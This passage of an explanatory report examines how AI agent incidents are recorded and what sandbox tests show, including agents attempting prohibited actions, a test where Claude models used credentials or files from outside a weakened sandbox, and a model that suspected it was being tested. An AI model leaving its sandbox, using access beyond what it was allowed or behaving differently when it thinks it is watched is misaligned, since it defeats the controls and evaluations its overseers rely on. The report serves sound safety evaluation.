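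Controlled tests give some idea of how much goes unreported. In one that Bouke cites, a strict policy blocked an action in 33 percent of 2,051 trials. In another, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but carried it out in only three.

The reports also can't show which weaknesses cause incidents. Open network access appears in 19 cases, which is a good reason to check for it, but nobody has counted the environments that had the same access but no incident. It is unclear from nine reports whether the agent could have completed its task within scope. Two readers judged this independently for all 22 reports and agreed on only 55 percent of them.

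Only one case in the record comes from ordinary use, but that doesn't show that deployed agents are safer than agents under test. Bouke could include only incidents with a published account from a responsible body. Developers log their own tests closely, and several published investigations in 2026. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files may never publish an account.

### Different models in the same weak sandbox

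A test with a fixed number of scenarios avoids some of these problems because it also records the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic ran such a test for the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

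| Model | Scenarios with use of outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The sandbox was weak by design, so the figures mostly reflect how the models behave when a barrier is easy to pass. The large improvement between the two Mythos models is therefore little evidence of how well Anthropic's real sandboxes work, but it shows that changing the model can reduce violations even when the barrier stays weak.

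A rate of 3.1 percent would still be far too high to justify leaving the barrier weak. Over 100 independent scenarios, the chance of at least one violation would be about 96 percent. The rate in ordinary work might be much lower, since few tasks offer such an easy opportunity, but it might also be higher. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. If it stayed inside the sandbox partly because it suspected a test, the 3.1 percent understates how often it would leave a similarly weak sandbox elsewhere.
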